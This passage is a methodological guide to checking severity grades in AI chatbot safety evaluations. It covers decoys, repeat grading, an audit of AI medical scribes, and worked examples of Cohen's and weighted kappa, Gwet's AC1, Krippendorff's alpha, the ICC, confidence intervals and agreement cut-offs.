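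In the mammography study *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, first readers of 99,013 mammograms recalled 2,928 women, 616 of whom had cancer. Blinded second readers recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers, which increased recalls by 21% and cancers found by 13%. A second reader who examined only the women already recalled would have found none of those 82. In screening, further tests separate cancers from false alarms. Evaluators of a chatbot have no such test, so they have to judge each additional severe grade themselves.

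Harm is harder to find when it comes from something an output leaves out. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on pairs of clinical notes, one intact and one with a known flaw. On a measure where chance is 50%, reviewers picked out the flawed note 79% to 94% of the time when it contained added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing. They did better when they first listed the facts from the consultation, then checked each one against the note. Human reviewers may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. A list is still sensible for either kind of rater. For a question about chest pain, the rubric can require advice on when to call an ambulance. Someone should write the list from the prompt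 before reading any responses, so that it does not reveal the first rater's findings.

Recomputing the share of severe responses doesn't require a clinician, but it can uncover large errors. If an export duplicates ten of the 400 responses, three of them severe, an analyst who misses the duplicates will report 35 of 410 (8.5%) instead of 32 of 400 (8%). The error is larger if the code counts moderate grades as severe, or counts prompts with a severe response instead of severe responses. The person who recounts should write new code from the written definition without knowing the first answer, because people tend to stop looking for errors once they get the number they expect.

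### Decoys and repeat grades

A decoy is an item with a known correct grade that evaluators mix in with the real ones. Harmless decoys show whether a rater accepts every suggestion of harm, and harmful ones show whether she reads closely enough to notice danger. The false errors that Riley and colleagues planted were decoys of the first type. Evaluators should look at each rater separately, because a group's median can hide an outlier. The median translator in that study left only 8.8% of the planted errors unchanged in Chinese–English and 13.5% in English–German, but one translator left nearly four in five.

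Zouhar and colleagues used the opposite kind of decoy. They damaged some translations, in one case by inserting a nonsensical phrase about squirrels, and left the damage unmarked. Annotators flagged it 56% of the time when working without AI marks and 71% of the time when working with them. These decoys test attention more than judgement. Useful decoys for a severity evaluation would include a harmful response that is fluent and well organised but contains one dangerous dose, and a harmless response that recommends a dose that sounds high but is correct. A panel should agree on each decoy's grade beforehand.

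Decoys can also change how people work afterwards. In the same study, annotators accepted 84% of the AI's suggestions in the document just before a decoy and 73% in the one just after. Evaluators should therefore spread decoys through the file and make them look ordinary. They should also use enough decoys to estimate each rater's rate of false acceptance. If a rater rejects all nine harmless decoys, the 95% Wilson interval for that rate still reaches 30%, and with 20 decoys it reaches 16%. Evaluators must remove the decoys from the data before calculating the share of severe responses.

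For a repeat grade, the same rater grades some items again without seeing her earlier answers. This measures her consistency and helps explain why two raters disagree. If the first clinician gives nearly all the same grades again but often differs from the second clinician, the two probably have different standards or different ideas of harm. If she disagrees with her own earlier grades as often as with her colleague's, discussing standards will achieve little.

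Raters can contradict their own earlier ratings surprisingly often. Zouhar and colleagues had about 30% of their annotators redo their work after two months. Without AI marks, the correlation between an annotator's two sets of overall scores was 0.222, lower than the 0.376 between different annotators. For scores calculated from marked errors, the correlations were 0.282 and 0.327, respectively. Much of the disagreement between annotators on that task may therefore have come from each annotator's own inconsistency.

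A rater who remembers her first grades can look more consistent than she is. *Closing the Loop* had some annotators label the same posts twice, in shuffled order, and acknowledges that the repetition could still have affected agreement. Waiting several weeks and mixing the repeats with new items both help. The company might have the first clinician regrade 30 responses, mostly ones she graded moderate or severe, because a change between those two grades alters the headline result. Regrading can't reveal a mistake that she makes every time.

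### An audit of AI medical scribes

AI scribes are programs that draft a clinical note from a consultation. In August 2026, Fox, Markham and colleagues audited three commercial scribes in *One note in three*. The scribes produced 565 notes from 142 recorded, simulated or scripted consultations, none with a real patient.

AI models did the first-stage grading. Claude Opus 5 searched every note 12 times and proposed 13,678 possible errors, then rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 both tried to refute each one, and GPT-5.4 decided when they disagreed. This panel kept 618 of them, and 177 notes (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%) contained at least one.

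Clinicians then checked samples. The lead author, a physician who had also designed the audit and written the severity rubric, did most of the checking. The lead author gives an address at a company, Composo, and the authors sell evaluation tools, although they report that they used none of their commercial products in the measurement. An outside clinician with no other role in the study checked a separate sample.

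| What the clinician judged | Physician author | Outside clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Findings the panel kept | 20 of 21 upheld (95.2%; Wilson interval 77.3% to 99.2%) | 12 of 12 upheld (75.8% to 100%) |
| Candidates the panel refused | 9 of 9 judged genuine | 4 of 4 judged genuine |
| Severity of the upheld findings | 16 of 20 matched the AI grade; 4 were one grade higher | 9 of 12 matched; 3 were one grade lower |

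To keep the second rating blind, the researchers shuffled kept and refused candidates together and removed every sign of the panel's verdict. A program also confirmed that the outside clinician's file contained no product names and that all items had the same layout. Each item included the full note and transcript, which a blinded rater still needs to see. In an earlier file of ten omissions that the panel had refused, most items showed only part of the note. The physician abstained on two of the ten, once explicitly because the rest of the note was missing.

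Each item stated the alleged failure and quoted the evidence for it, so the clinicians were regrading existing findings. Their answers help estimate how many findings were false alarms, but not how many errors the models failed to flag. The outside clinician rated all 16 items "genuine", and the physician gave that rating to 29 of 30. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that these answers can't show whether nearly all the failures were real or the clinicians tended to accept whatever was flagged.

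The nine refused candidates could not show whether the rater agrees with everything, because many of them may have been genuine failures. The researchers had drawn them from candidates that the panel considered important but refused, often because it judged them immaterial or a matter of documentation convention. If the nine had been decoys, meaning invented claims that the transcript plainly contradicted, accepting them all would have exposed a rater who agrees with everything, and rejecting them all would have made the 20 of 21 far more convincing. The two clinicians also saw different items, so their results can't show whether they agree with each other.

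The physician also graded the severity of 20 facts blind, as critical, supporting or peripheral. These facts came from the companion paper on omissions, not from the 618 findings. The physician's grades matched those of the AI models on 14 of the 20 facts (70%, Wilson interval 48% to 86%) and differed by one grade on the other six. Linear weighted kappa was 0.63 (interval 0.32 to 0.86). This result shows only that the physician who wrote the rubric can apply it much as the models do.

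On the audit's own findings, the two clinicians together matched 25 of 32 AI grades, or 78%. The models had graded 476 of 617 findings critical, so someone who called every finding critical without reading it would match about 77% of the AI grades, nearly the same rate.

The companion paper also shows how far severity grades can move when blinding ends. Grading blind, the physician confirmed one of ten facts that an AI system had called critical. After a reconciliation in which the earlier grades were visible, the number rose to six. Fox and colleagues attribute half of the gap to context that the physician had not weighed in the quick blind pass, which is a good reason to change a grade. The rest could be anchoring. If the researchers had not kept and reported both figures, readers could not ask how much of the change was justified.

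### The same standard for both ratings

A second experiment in the scribe audit changed only the standard for verifying a candidate. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 review 1,295 of the candidates, from 115 notes, again with the same evidence and settings. They had originally instructed it to refute a candidate if it defensibly could, and to refute when uncertain. This time they instructed it to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even if minor or arguable. The share of candidates it verified rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Every candidate that passed under the strict instruction also passed under the lenient one.

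The headline figure would have changed just as much. The full panel verified at least one failure in 27.8% of these 115 notes, compared with 96.5% under the lenient instruction. Changing the reviewer also had an effect, though a smaller one. GPT-5.5 alone, with the strict instruction, verified 17.8% of candidates and flagged 54.8% of notes.

Re-deriving a count therefore tests it only if both people apply the same standard. If one team had reported 27.8% and another 96.5%, both could have followed their own instructions correctly, and the gap would not be evidence that either had made a mistake. Agreement can also mislead when the standards differ. The audit's clinicians judged whether each item was a genuine documentation failure, rather than applying the panel's strict instruction, and they accepted 32 of the 33 findings and all 13 refused candidates. This supports the claim that few of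 the 618 findings are false alarms by an ordinary clinical standard. It does not confirm the 31.3%, because many of the refused candidates would also count by that standard. The panel refused 1,697 candidates that it had rated important, nearly three times as many as it kept.

A written rubric makes it easier to keep the standard consistent. In the companion paper, two AI models that graded the importance of clinical details without a rubric had a kappa of 0.177, while two models that used one had a kappa of 0.662. The rubric may not explain the whole difference, because the models and the items also differed.

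For the chatbot evaluation, the company should save the rubric that the first clinician used and give the second clinician the same version, including the threshold, the assumptions about the patient and the outcome, and which grade to choose when in doubt. If the company suspects that the rubric is too lenient, it can have both clinicians regrade the sample under a stricter version and report the rate under each version.

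## Measuring agreement between two or more raters

The company now has two independent grades for each of the 100 responses in the overlap sample. The first clinician's grades are in the rows and the second clinician's are in the columns.

| First clinician | Second: none | Second: mild | Second: moderate | Second: severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 60 |
| Mild | 5 | 12 | 3 | 0 | 20 |
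| Moderate | 1 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 12 |
| Severe | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 58 | 22 | 14 | 6 | 100 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right holds the responses that both clinicians graded the same. Evaluators should publish this table because readers can then calculate any two-rater measure from it.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items with matching grades, here (52 + 12 + 7 + 5) / 100 = 76%. It is easy to understand, but it can be high even when one rater is not judging the items. The University of York's *Cohen’s Kappa*, a set of teaching notes, gives an invented example in which observer A answers "no" for 80 of 100 subjects. Observers B and C each agree with A on 80 subjects, although B answers "no" 80 times and C answers "no" every time.

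Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement two raters would reach if their grades were unrelated but each still used every grade as often as before. The first clinician graded 60% of responses none and the second 58%, so by chance both would grade 0.60 × 0.58, or 34.8%, none. Adding the same product for the other grades gives the expected agreement:

0.60 × 0.58 + 0.20 × 0.22 + 0.12 × 0.14 + 0.08 × 0.06 = 0.4136

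If *A* is the observed agreement and *E* the expected agreement, then:

κ = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*) = (0.76 − 0.4136) / (1 − 0.4136) = 0.59

Kappa is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. In the York example, it is 0.37 for A and B, and 0 for A and C.

It can also be calculated from disagreements. The clinicians disagreed on 24 responses, and unrelated grades would have produced 58.64 disagreements on average. The result is 1 − 24/58.64 = 0.59, which means the clinicians had 59% fewer disagreements than that average.

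The word "chance" can mislead here, because neither clinician was guessing. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that nobody observes *E* directly, and that it depends on an assumed model of how raters assign grades. Scott's pi uses a slightly different model from kappa. It averages the two raters' frequencies for each grade, then adds the squares of those averages. For this table *E* becomes 0.59² + 0.21² + 0.13² + 0.07² = 0.414, and pi is 0.59, the same as kappa. Pi and kappa differ noticeably only when the raters use the grades at very different rates.

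Fleiss' kappa extends pi to three or more raters. For each item, *A* is the share of pairs of raters who gave the same grade. If three of four raters grade a response moderate and one grades it severe, three of the six pairs match, so *A* is 0.5. The average of *A* over all items goes into the same formula as before, with *E* calculated from the pooled frequencies. James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus* that every item must have the same number of grades.

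### Weighted kappa

Ordinary kappa counts a disagreement between "none" and "severe" the same as one between "none" and "mild". Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily. Linear weights are proportional to the number of steps between the two grades. Quadratic weights are proportional to the square of that number, so a two-step disagreement counts four times as much as a one-step one.

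The calculation needs the observed and expected number of responses at each distance. The expected number for any cell is its row total times its column total, divided by 100.

| Steps apart | Observed | Expected | Linear weight | Quadratic weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | 41.36 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 32.08 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 18.32 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 8.24 | 3 | 9 |

Weighted kappa is 1 minus the weighted sum of observed disagreements divided by the weighted sum of expected ones:

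- Linear: 1 − (20 × 1 + 4 × 2) / (32.08 × 1 + 18.32 × 2 + 8.24 × 3) = 1 − 28/93.44 = 0.70
- Quadratic: 1 − (20 × 1 + 4 × 4) / (32.08 × 1 + 18.32 × 4 + 8.24 × 9) = 1 − 36/179.52 = 0.80

The same grades therefore give a kappa of 0.59, 0.70 or 0.80, depending on the weights, and an evaluator who sees all three before choosing can report the highest. The choice of weights can matter even more in real data. In a study cited in notes from the University of York, a family doctor and a health visitor rated the physical health of 366 people. Kappa was 0.13 without weights, 0.23 with linear weights and 0.35 with quadratic weights. According to the notes, evaluators should fix the weights in advance and state them. Cohen recommended that a committee of experts choose them, but the notes' author suspects that most people use whatever their software offers.

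Neither set of standard weights fits a safety evaluation especially well. Both give a disagreement between none and mild the same weight as one between moderate and severe, although only the second affects the share of serious outcomes. Evaluators can instead give a weight of 1 to disagreements that cross the threshold for a serious outcome and 0 to all others. This produces the same kappa as merging the grades into two categories, serious and not serious.

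### Agreement on whether a response is severe

For the headline result, the only question is whether each clinician graded a response severe.

| First clinician | Second: severe | Second: not severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Not severe | 1 | 91 | 92 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 96 of 100 responses. The agreement expected by chance is 0.08 × 0.06 + 0.92 × 0.94 = 0.8696, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.8696) / (1 − 0.8696) = 0.69.

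Most of the 96% comes from the 91 responses that neither clinician considered severe. Specific agreement leaves these out. For "severe", it is twice the number of responses both called severe, divided by the total number of severe grades the two gave:

2 × 5 / (8 + 6) = 0.71

So if one clinician graded a response severe, the other did too about 71% of the time. Specific agreement for "not severe" is 2 × 91 / (92 + 94) = 0.98. Evaluators should report both figures, because when severe responses are rare, agreement on "not severe" can stay close to 1 even if the raters never agree that a response is severe.

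Percent agreement alone can mislead, because it can rise with the severity threshold while kappa does not. The clinicians agree on whether there is any harm in 86% of responses, whether it is moderate or worse in 90%, and whether it is severe in 96%. The corresponding kappas are 0.71, 0.69 and 0.69. Percent agreement rises because fewer responses reach the higher thresholds, and the clinicians are no better at recognising severe harm than mild harm.

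### Why rare outcomes pull the measures apart

In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa. One is that raters can agree on nearly everything and still have a low kappa if most items fall into one category. In the table below, agreement stays at 96% and only the distribution of the 100 responses changes. The table also includes AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed as a remedy.

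| Both severe | First only | Second only | Neither | Kappa | AC1 | Specific agreement on "severe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2 | 2 | 48 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 91 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 96 | −0.02 | 0.96 | 0 |

In the last row, the raters never agree that a response is severe. Neither percent agreement nor AC1 shows this. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* also found that kappa was negative and AC1 was close to percent agreement when all the agreement was in one cell.

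Kappa falls even if the raters' accuracy stays the same. The University of York notes derive a formula for two raters who are each correct with probability *q*, whatever the true answer, when a share *p* of the items truly belongs to the first category:

κ = *p*(1 − *p*) / [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*) / (1 − 2*q*)²]

If both raters are right 95% of the time, they agree on 90.5% of items however common severe harm is. But kappa falls as severe harm becomes rarer, from 0.81 when half the responses are severe to 0.56 when 8% are and 0.25 when 2% are. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* warns that this paradox of high agreement and low kappa tends to appear once one outcome makes up more than 60% of the items. Under the York formula, that threshold seems too low, because kappa would fall only from 0.81 to 0.80 as the outcome's share rose from 50% to 60%. At 90%, kappa would be 0.61.

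Some statisticians do not consider this a fault. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) cites Kraemer and colleagues, who say that high reliability is hard to achieve with any measure when the subjects are very alike. The example of the 95%-accurate raters supports this view. If 2% of responses are truly severe, such a rater will correctly call 1.9% of all responses severe and wrongly call another 4.9% severe. Nearly three-quarters of her severe grades will be wrong, so a low kappa is a fair warning about the headline figure. However, the York notes call equal accuracy for both categories a very strong assumption, and a real rater would probably be wrong less often about harmless responses.

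When an outcome is rare, kappa comes close to specific agreement on that outcome, as the 0.69 and 0.71 above show. Readers of a safety evaluation often want to know how well the raters agree on the rare outcome.

The dependence on rarity also affects enriched samples. In the company's enriched sample, weighting the responses to represent the full 400 raised percent agreement from 86% to 94% but lowered kappa from 0.65 to 0.61.

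Feinstein and Cicchetti's other paradox is that kappa can be higher when the raters' totals differ more. If two raters agree on 60 of 100 responses and each calls 70 harmful, kappa is 0.05. If they still agree on 60, but one calls 70 harmful and the other only 30, kappa rises to 0.31. In the second case the stricter rater flags every response that the milder one flags, so their judgements are clearly related even though their standards differ widely. Evaluators should therefore report each rater's share of severe grades next to kappa.

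### Gwet's AC1 and the objections to it

Gwet justified AC1 in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008). He assumed that raters are certain about some items and guess about others. With two categories, a guess is like tossing a coin and produces a match half the time. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet estimated it from how evenly the grades are split. If π is the average of the two raters' severe shares, his estimate of guessing is 4π(1 − π). This is 1 when the grades are evenly split and close to 0 when one grade dominates. Half of it is chance agreement:

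*E* = 2π(1 − π) = 2 × 0.07 × 0.93 = 0.1302

AC1 = (0.96 − 0.1302) / (1 − 0.1302) = 0.95

With more than two grades, *E* is the sum of π(1 − π) over the grades, divided by the number of grades minus one. For the four-grade table, *E* is 0.195 and AC1 is 0.70. AC2 is the weighted version of AC1 and gives partial credit when raters choose nearby grades. With quadratic weights, AC2 is 0.91 for the same table.

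Gwet mainly objects to kappa's chance term. He explains in AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* that multiplying the raters' frequencies gives a probability of agreement only if their ratings are independent. Two competent raters' ratings of the same response are not independent. AC1 also often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa in simulations by Konstantinidis and colleagues, cited in *Multi-Label Agreement*.

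*Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) compared measures on about a million possible two-by-two tables and also favoured AC1 over kappa. But its benchmark was the G-index, which sets chance agreement at one half for two categories and so equals twice the percent agreement minus one. The G-index ignores how rare an outcome is, so any measure that accounts for rarity was bound to do badly against it.

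*Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) gives the most thorough criticism. It shows that 2π(1 − π) is the probability that two unrelated raters would disagree if both rate the same share π of items as severe. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. Expected disagreement shrinks as an outcome becomes rarer, so AC1 rises towards 1 where kappa falls.

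AC1 can also be high when raters' grades are unrelated. If two people ignored the responses and each marked a random 7% as severe, they would agree on about 87% of responses. AC1 would be about 0.85 and kappa about 0. Vach and Gerke give a more extreme case, in which both raters rate 90% of items positive and their positive ratings overlap as little as possible. AC1 is then 0.76 and kappa is −0.11. Vach and Gerke also dispute Gwet's claim that AC1 is less biased, because he measured bias against a true value defined within AC1's own framework.

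*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which used language models to track AI harms in social media comments, reported percent agreement, kappa and AC1. Kappa fell to 0.000 in subsets where one annotator chose the same category every time. The paper attributes this to rarity and relies on the other two measures as evidence of strong reliability. But an annotator who never uses the second category provides no evidence that they can recognise it, which is what a kappa of 0 means. AC1 is worth reporting only alongside kappa and the table of counts.

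### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, with gaps in the data, and with both ordered and unordered grades:

α = 1 − *D*o / *D*e

Here *D*o is the average disagreement between two grades of the same item. *D*e is the average disagreement between two grades drawn at random from all the grades, regardless of rater or item. The evaluator chooses how to measure the distance between grades.

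For unordered categories, any mismatch counts as 1. The 200 grades in the overlap sample are 118 none, 42 mild, 26 moderate and 14 severe, so *D*e is 0.589. With *D*o at 0.24, alpha is 0.59. AgreeStat shows that alpha in this case is Scott's pi with a small correction for sample size, not Cohen's kappa, as James says. With 100 responses, this correction is negligible.

If the distance is the squared number of steps, *D*o is 0.36, *D*e is 1.804 and alpha is 0.80, matching kappa with quadratic weights. The version for ordinal data gives 0.77. It measures the distance between two levels by the number of ratings that lie between them, counting half of those at each end. The distance from none to mild is (118 + 42) / 2 = 80, and the distance from moderate to severe is (26 + 14) / 2 = 20. Because alpha squares these distances, a split between none and mild counts 16 times as much as one between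 moderate and severe. Ordinal alpha avoids assuming equal steps, but in a safety evaluation it gives the least weight to disagreements among the rare, serious levels. Evaluators who use it should also report agreement at the threshold.

Alpha works even when each of ten clinicians grades a different part of the data, as long as many items have at least two grades. The calculation drops items with only one grade, so the 300 responses outside the company's overlap sample don't affect alpha.

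### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) treats grades as numbers and divides their variance into parts. Some variance comes from real differences between items, some from raters who are generally stricter or milder, and the rest from everything else. For a single rater it is:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + remaining variance)

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) can measure either absolute agreement or consistency. The consistency version leaves rater variance out of the denominator, so it ignores constant differences between raters. In James's notation, the single-rater versions are ICC(2,1) for absolute agreement and ICC(3,1) for consistency.

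With grades coded from 0 to 3, both are 0.80 in the overlap sample because the two clinicians have the same mean grade, 0.68. The clinicians' severe shares still differ, at 8% and 6%, so equal means do not guarantee equal headline results.

Suppose instead that the scale had a fifth grade, death, and the second clinician graded every response exactly one step higher than the first. Consistency would be a perfect 1, but absolute agreement would be 0.65, and alpha with squared distances would be 0.58. The first clinician would grade 8% of responses as severe or worse, and the second would grade 20% that way. An evaluation that reports such a share therefore needs absolute agreement. Consistency is enough only if the grades will be used to rank items.

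Evaluators also have to say whether the ICC describes one rater or the average of several. The average has a higher ICC because averaging cancels out some of the raters' differences. If *r* is the single-rater ICC and *k* the number of raters, the ICC of their average is about *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). For the two clinicians this is 2 × 0.80 / 1.80 = 0.89. The company should report 0.80, because three-quarters of its responses have only one grade. The difference was much larger in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, where Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) reported an ICC of 0.27 for a single psychiatrist and 0.53 for the average of three.

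The ICC assumes that steps between grades are equal. James also lists normally distributed data as an assumption, but severity grades are rarely distributed that way when most responses are harmless. The ICC suits scores on a long scale better than four or five severity grades.

### A narrow range of grades

Alpha and the ICC both compare disagreement about the same item with the variation among all the grades. If the items are very similar, the grades vary little overall, and both measures fall even if the raters are just as careful. Statisticians call this restriction of range.

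The overlap sample contains 75 responses that both clinicians graded none or mild. Suppose a safer chatbot had produced only these. The clinicians would give the same grade to 64 of the 75, so exact agreement would rise from 76% to 85%. But the ICC, alpha with squared distances and quadratic weighted kappa would all drop from 0.80 to 0.59. Ratings of a safer system can therefore appear less reliable, and agreement figures from two systems are comparable only if their outputs vary similarly in severity.

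*From Judgments to Issues* (2026) shows the problem in real data. Two annotators gave nearly every legal summary a 4 or a 5, and small changes in their grades could change kappa greatly, even making it negative. On a measure where their counts were well spread out, weighted kappa was 0.91 with linear weights and 0.85 with quadratic weights.

A low value can result mainly from raters having different standards rather than from a narrow range. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, one psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2 out of 5 for how clearly they set out the limits of an AI system, while another psychiatrist's average was 1.69 points higher. A more varied set of responses would not have removed this difference in standards. To tell the two explanations apart, evaluators can report the average gap between raters in scale steps, which does not depend on how varied the items are. This gap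 is 0.28 steps in the overlap sample and 0.15 among the 75 milder responses.

### Confidence intervals for agreement

An agreement figure from 100 responses is an estimate, and another 100 would give a different one. The University of York notes give an approximate standard error for kappa, where *n* is the number of items:

SE = √[*A*(1 − *A*) / (*n*(1 − *E*)²)]

The standard error for the four-grade table is 0.073. Kappa plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.73. The notes recommend this method only if there are more than about five agreements and five disagreements, and the clinicians disagreed only four times on the question of severe or not.

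A bootstrap interval doesn't require the estimates to follow a normal distribution, and it works for all the measures above. The company draws 100 responses at random from the overlap sample, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear several times and others not at all. It keeps each response's two grades together and calculates the measure for the new set. After about 2,000 repetitions, the number Jafari and colleagues used, it discards the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results, and the interval is the range of those that remain.

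For kappa on whether a response is severe, this gives an interval from about 0.3 to 0.94. With only 100 responses, we can't tell whether the clinicians' agreement on the result that matters most is weak or excellent. Cicchetti and Fleiss, in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, found that weighted kappa needs a minimum of 20 to 100 cases, depending on the number of grades. They tested whether the statistical theory holds at that size, so the interval can still be too wide to be useful when a study meets their minimum.

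Because responses to the same prompt tend to be alike, the company should draw 40 prompts at random with replacement and include all the double-graded responses to each one. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.014 between two AI scorers, with confidence intervals calculated in two ways. Resampling each combination of scenario and model gave −0.007 to 0.039. Resampling whole scenarios gave −0.015 to 0.047, which is about a third wider.

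The bootstrap fails when raters never disagree, because every resample then shows perfect agreement and the interval has no width. In Allaf and Ozcan's orthodontic audit, for example, two coders agreed on all 50 responses. A Wilson interval for percent agreement, which runs from 93% to 100%, would have been more informative. Resampling items also doesn't measure how other raters would have graded them, so an interval from two clinicians applies only to those two.

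### Cut-offs and why they make poor pass marks

Evaluators often describe agreement with labels from one of three schemes. Landis and Koch proposed one for kappa in 1977. Jafari and colleagues used Cicchetti's scheme for the ICC and Krippendorff's for alpha.

| Scheme | Bands |
|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | 0 or less poor; up to 0.20 slight; 0.21–0.40 fair; 0.41–0.60 moderate; 0.61–0.80 substantial; above 0.80 almost perfect |
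| Cicchetti | Below 0.40 poor; 0.40–0.59 fair; 0.60–0.74 good; 0.75 or more excellent |
| Krippendorff | Below 0.67 too unreliable for conclusions; 0.67–0.79 acceptable; 0.80 or more good |

Cut-offs for agreement give readers a rough guide, and fixing one in advance stops evaluators from calling any result good enough. But the cut-offs have little justification. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged their cut-offs were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guide.

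The label also depends on the measure. On the four-grade table, the clinicians' agreement is moderate by unweighted kappa and substantial by linear weighted kappa. By Krippendorff's cut-offs, their ratings are too unreliable if the grades count as unordered categories, acceptable with the ordinal distance and good with squared steps. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, which Gwet co-wrote, agreement on the same ratings of personality disorder was moderate by kappa (0.565) and substantial by AC1 (0.757). Vach and Gerke argue against applying the Landis–Koch labels to AC1, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives the same advice.

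The mix of items can also move the result across several bands. Agreement between the 95%-accurate raters described above would count as almost perfect if half of the responses were severe, moderate if 8% were, and fair if 2% were. Evaluators who need a result above 0.80 could get one by adding obviously dangerous and obviously harmless responses to the sample.

Meeting a universal cut-off also doesn't show that the ratings are good enough for their purpose. A kappa of 0.69 may be high enough to show that one chatbot's severe rate is five times another's, but far too low to decide whether a rate is above or below 8%. James describes a proposal by Wong and colleagues to replace universal cut-offs with benchmarks from replications of the same task.

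A better use of a threshold is to decide beforehand what to do if agreement is low. For example, the company might commit to having a second clinician grade all 400 responses if specific agreement on "severe" falls below 0.8. A result of 0.71 would then require the second grading.

### Which measures to report

The choice of agreement measure depends mainly on how many raters there are, whether they all graded the same items, and how the evaluators will use the grades.

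| Design | What to report |
|---|---|
| Two raters, ordered severity grades | The full table, percent agreement, and weighted kappa with weights fixed in advance |
| Two raters, serious outcome or not | The four counts, each rater's serious share, kappa, and specific agreement for both categories; AC1 only as an addition |
| Three or more raters, the same number of grades per item, unordered categories | Fleiss' kappa or alpha, and each rater's frequencies |
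| Several raters, each grading part of the data | Alpha, with the distance stated and the number of items that have two or more grades |
| Numerical scores that the evaluators will average | The ICC for absolute agreement, for both a single rater and the average |
| An enriched sample | The raw table, and every measure recalculated with the sampling weights |

Evaluators should report each measure with a confidence interval that accounts for clustering. They should also state which form of ICC they used, because "ICC = 0.80" could refer to any of several quantities. If they report the share of responses rated severe, they should also report how well raters agreed on which responses met that threshold, because a high weighted kappa can come mostly from the many responses that both raters consider harmless or nearly so.

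## How far raters have agreed on severity and why they differ

In published evaluations, chance-corrected agreement between raters on harm ranges from about zero to nearly 0.8. Because these figures also depend on the rubric, the mix of responses and what the evaluators counted as agreement, they can't be used to rank clinicians by skill.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

The lowest figures come from Jafari and colleagues, who wrote 90 prompts like those people with mental-health problems might send to a chatbot. They covered ten risks, such as supporting suicidal thoughts, reinforcing hallucinations and punishing behaviour related to attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The prompts varied in how severe the user's symptoms were and how directly the user described them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90 prompts, giving 360 responses.

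Three psychiatrists, A, B and C, then graded every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors without knowing which model had written it. Two of the factors were how bad the harm could be if the user followed the response and how likely the user was to act on anything harmful. Before grading, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, grading practice examples and discussing their differences. The table shows five of the eight factors.

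| Factor | Mean grade, A | Mean grade, B | Mean grade, C | ICC for one rater | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of potential harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 | 0.209 |
| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 | −0.203 |

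For severity, the 95% confidence interval for the ICC is 0.102 to 0.272. The point estimate implies that less than a fifth of the variance in severity grades came from differences between the responses. Averaging the three psychiatrists' grades raises the ICC to 0.406, just inside the band that Cicchetti calls fair. Alpha was about zero, which means the psychiatrists agreed no more than they would by chance. Jafari and colleagues say that alpha suits ordinal data, but they don't say which distance between grades they used, so it is hard to say why alpha is so much lower than the ICC.

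Jafari and colleagues also measured the average distance of a response's three grades from their mean. If two psychiatrists give the same grade and the third is one step away, this distance is 0.44. It averaged 0.602 for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. They call this a high-stakes paradox, because they expected clearer safety rules for suicide to produce more agreement.

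The paradox is weaker than it sounds, because the gap between suicide and ADHD is about a seventh of a step (0.137, interval 0.024 to 0.256) and compares the second-highest of ten categories with the lowest. The distances average over all eight factors, so part of the gap may come from empathy or disclaimers instead of harm. Harmless responses are also easy to agree on, so the psychiatrists would have had little to disagree about if nearly every ADHD response deserved the top grade for safety.

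### What the psychiatrists said about their grades

Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes after the grading. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a response could hurt someone, and generally passed responses that avoided active harm. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and considered a safe but cold response a failure. Psychiatrist C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the three psychiatrists held coherent but incompatible clinical standards, and that an average of their grades does not reflect the judgement of any of them.

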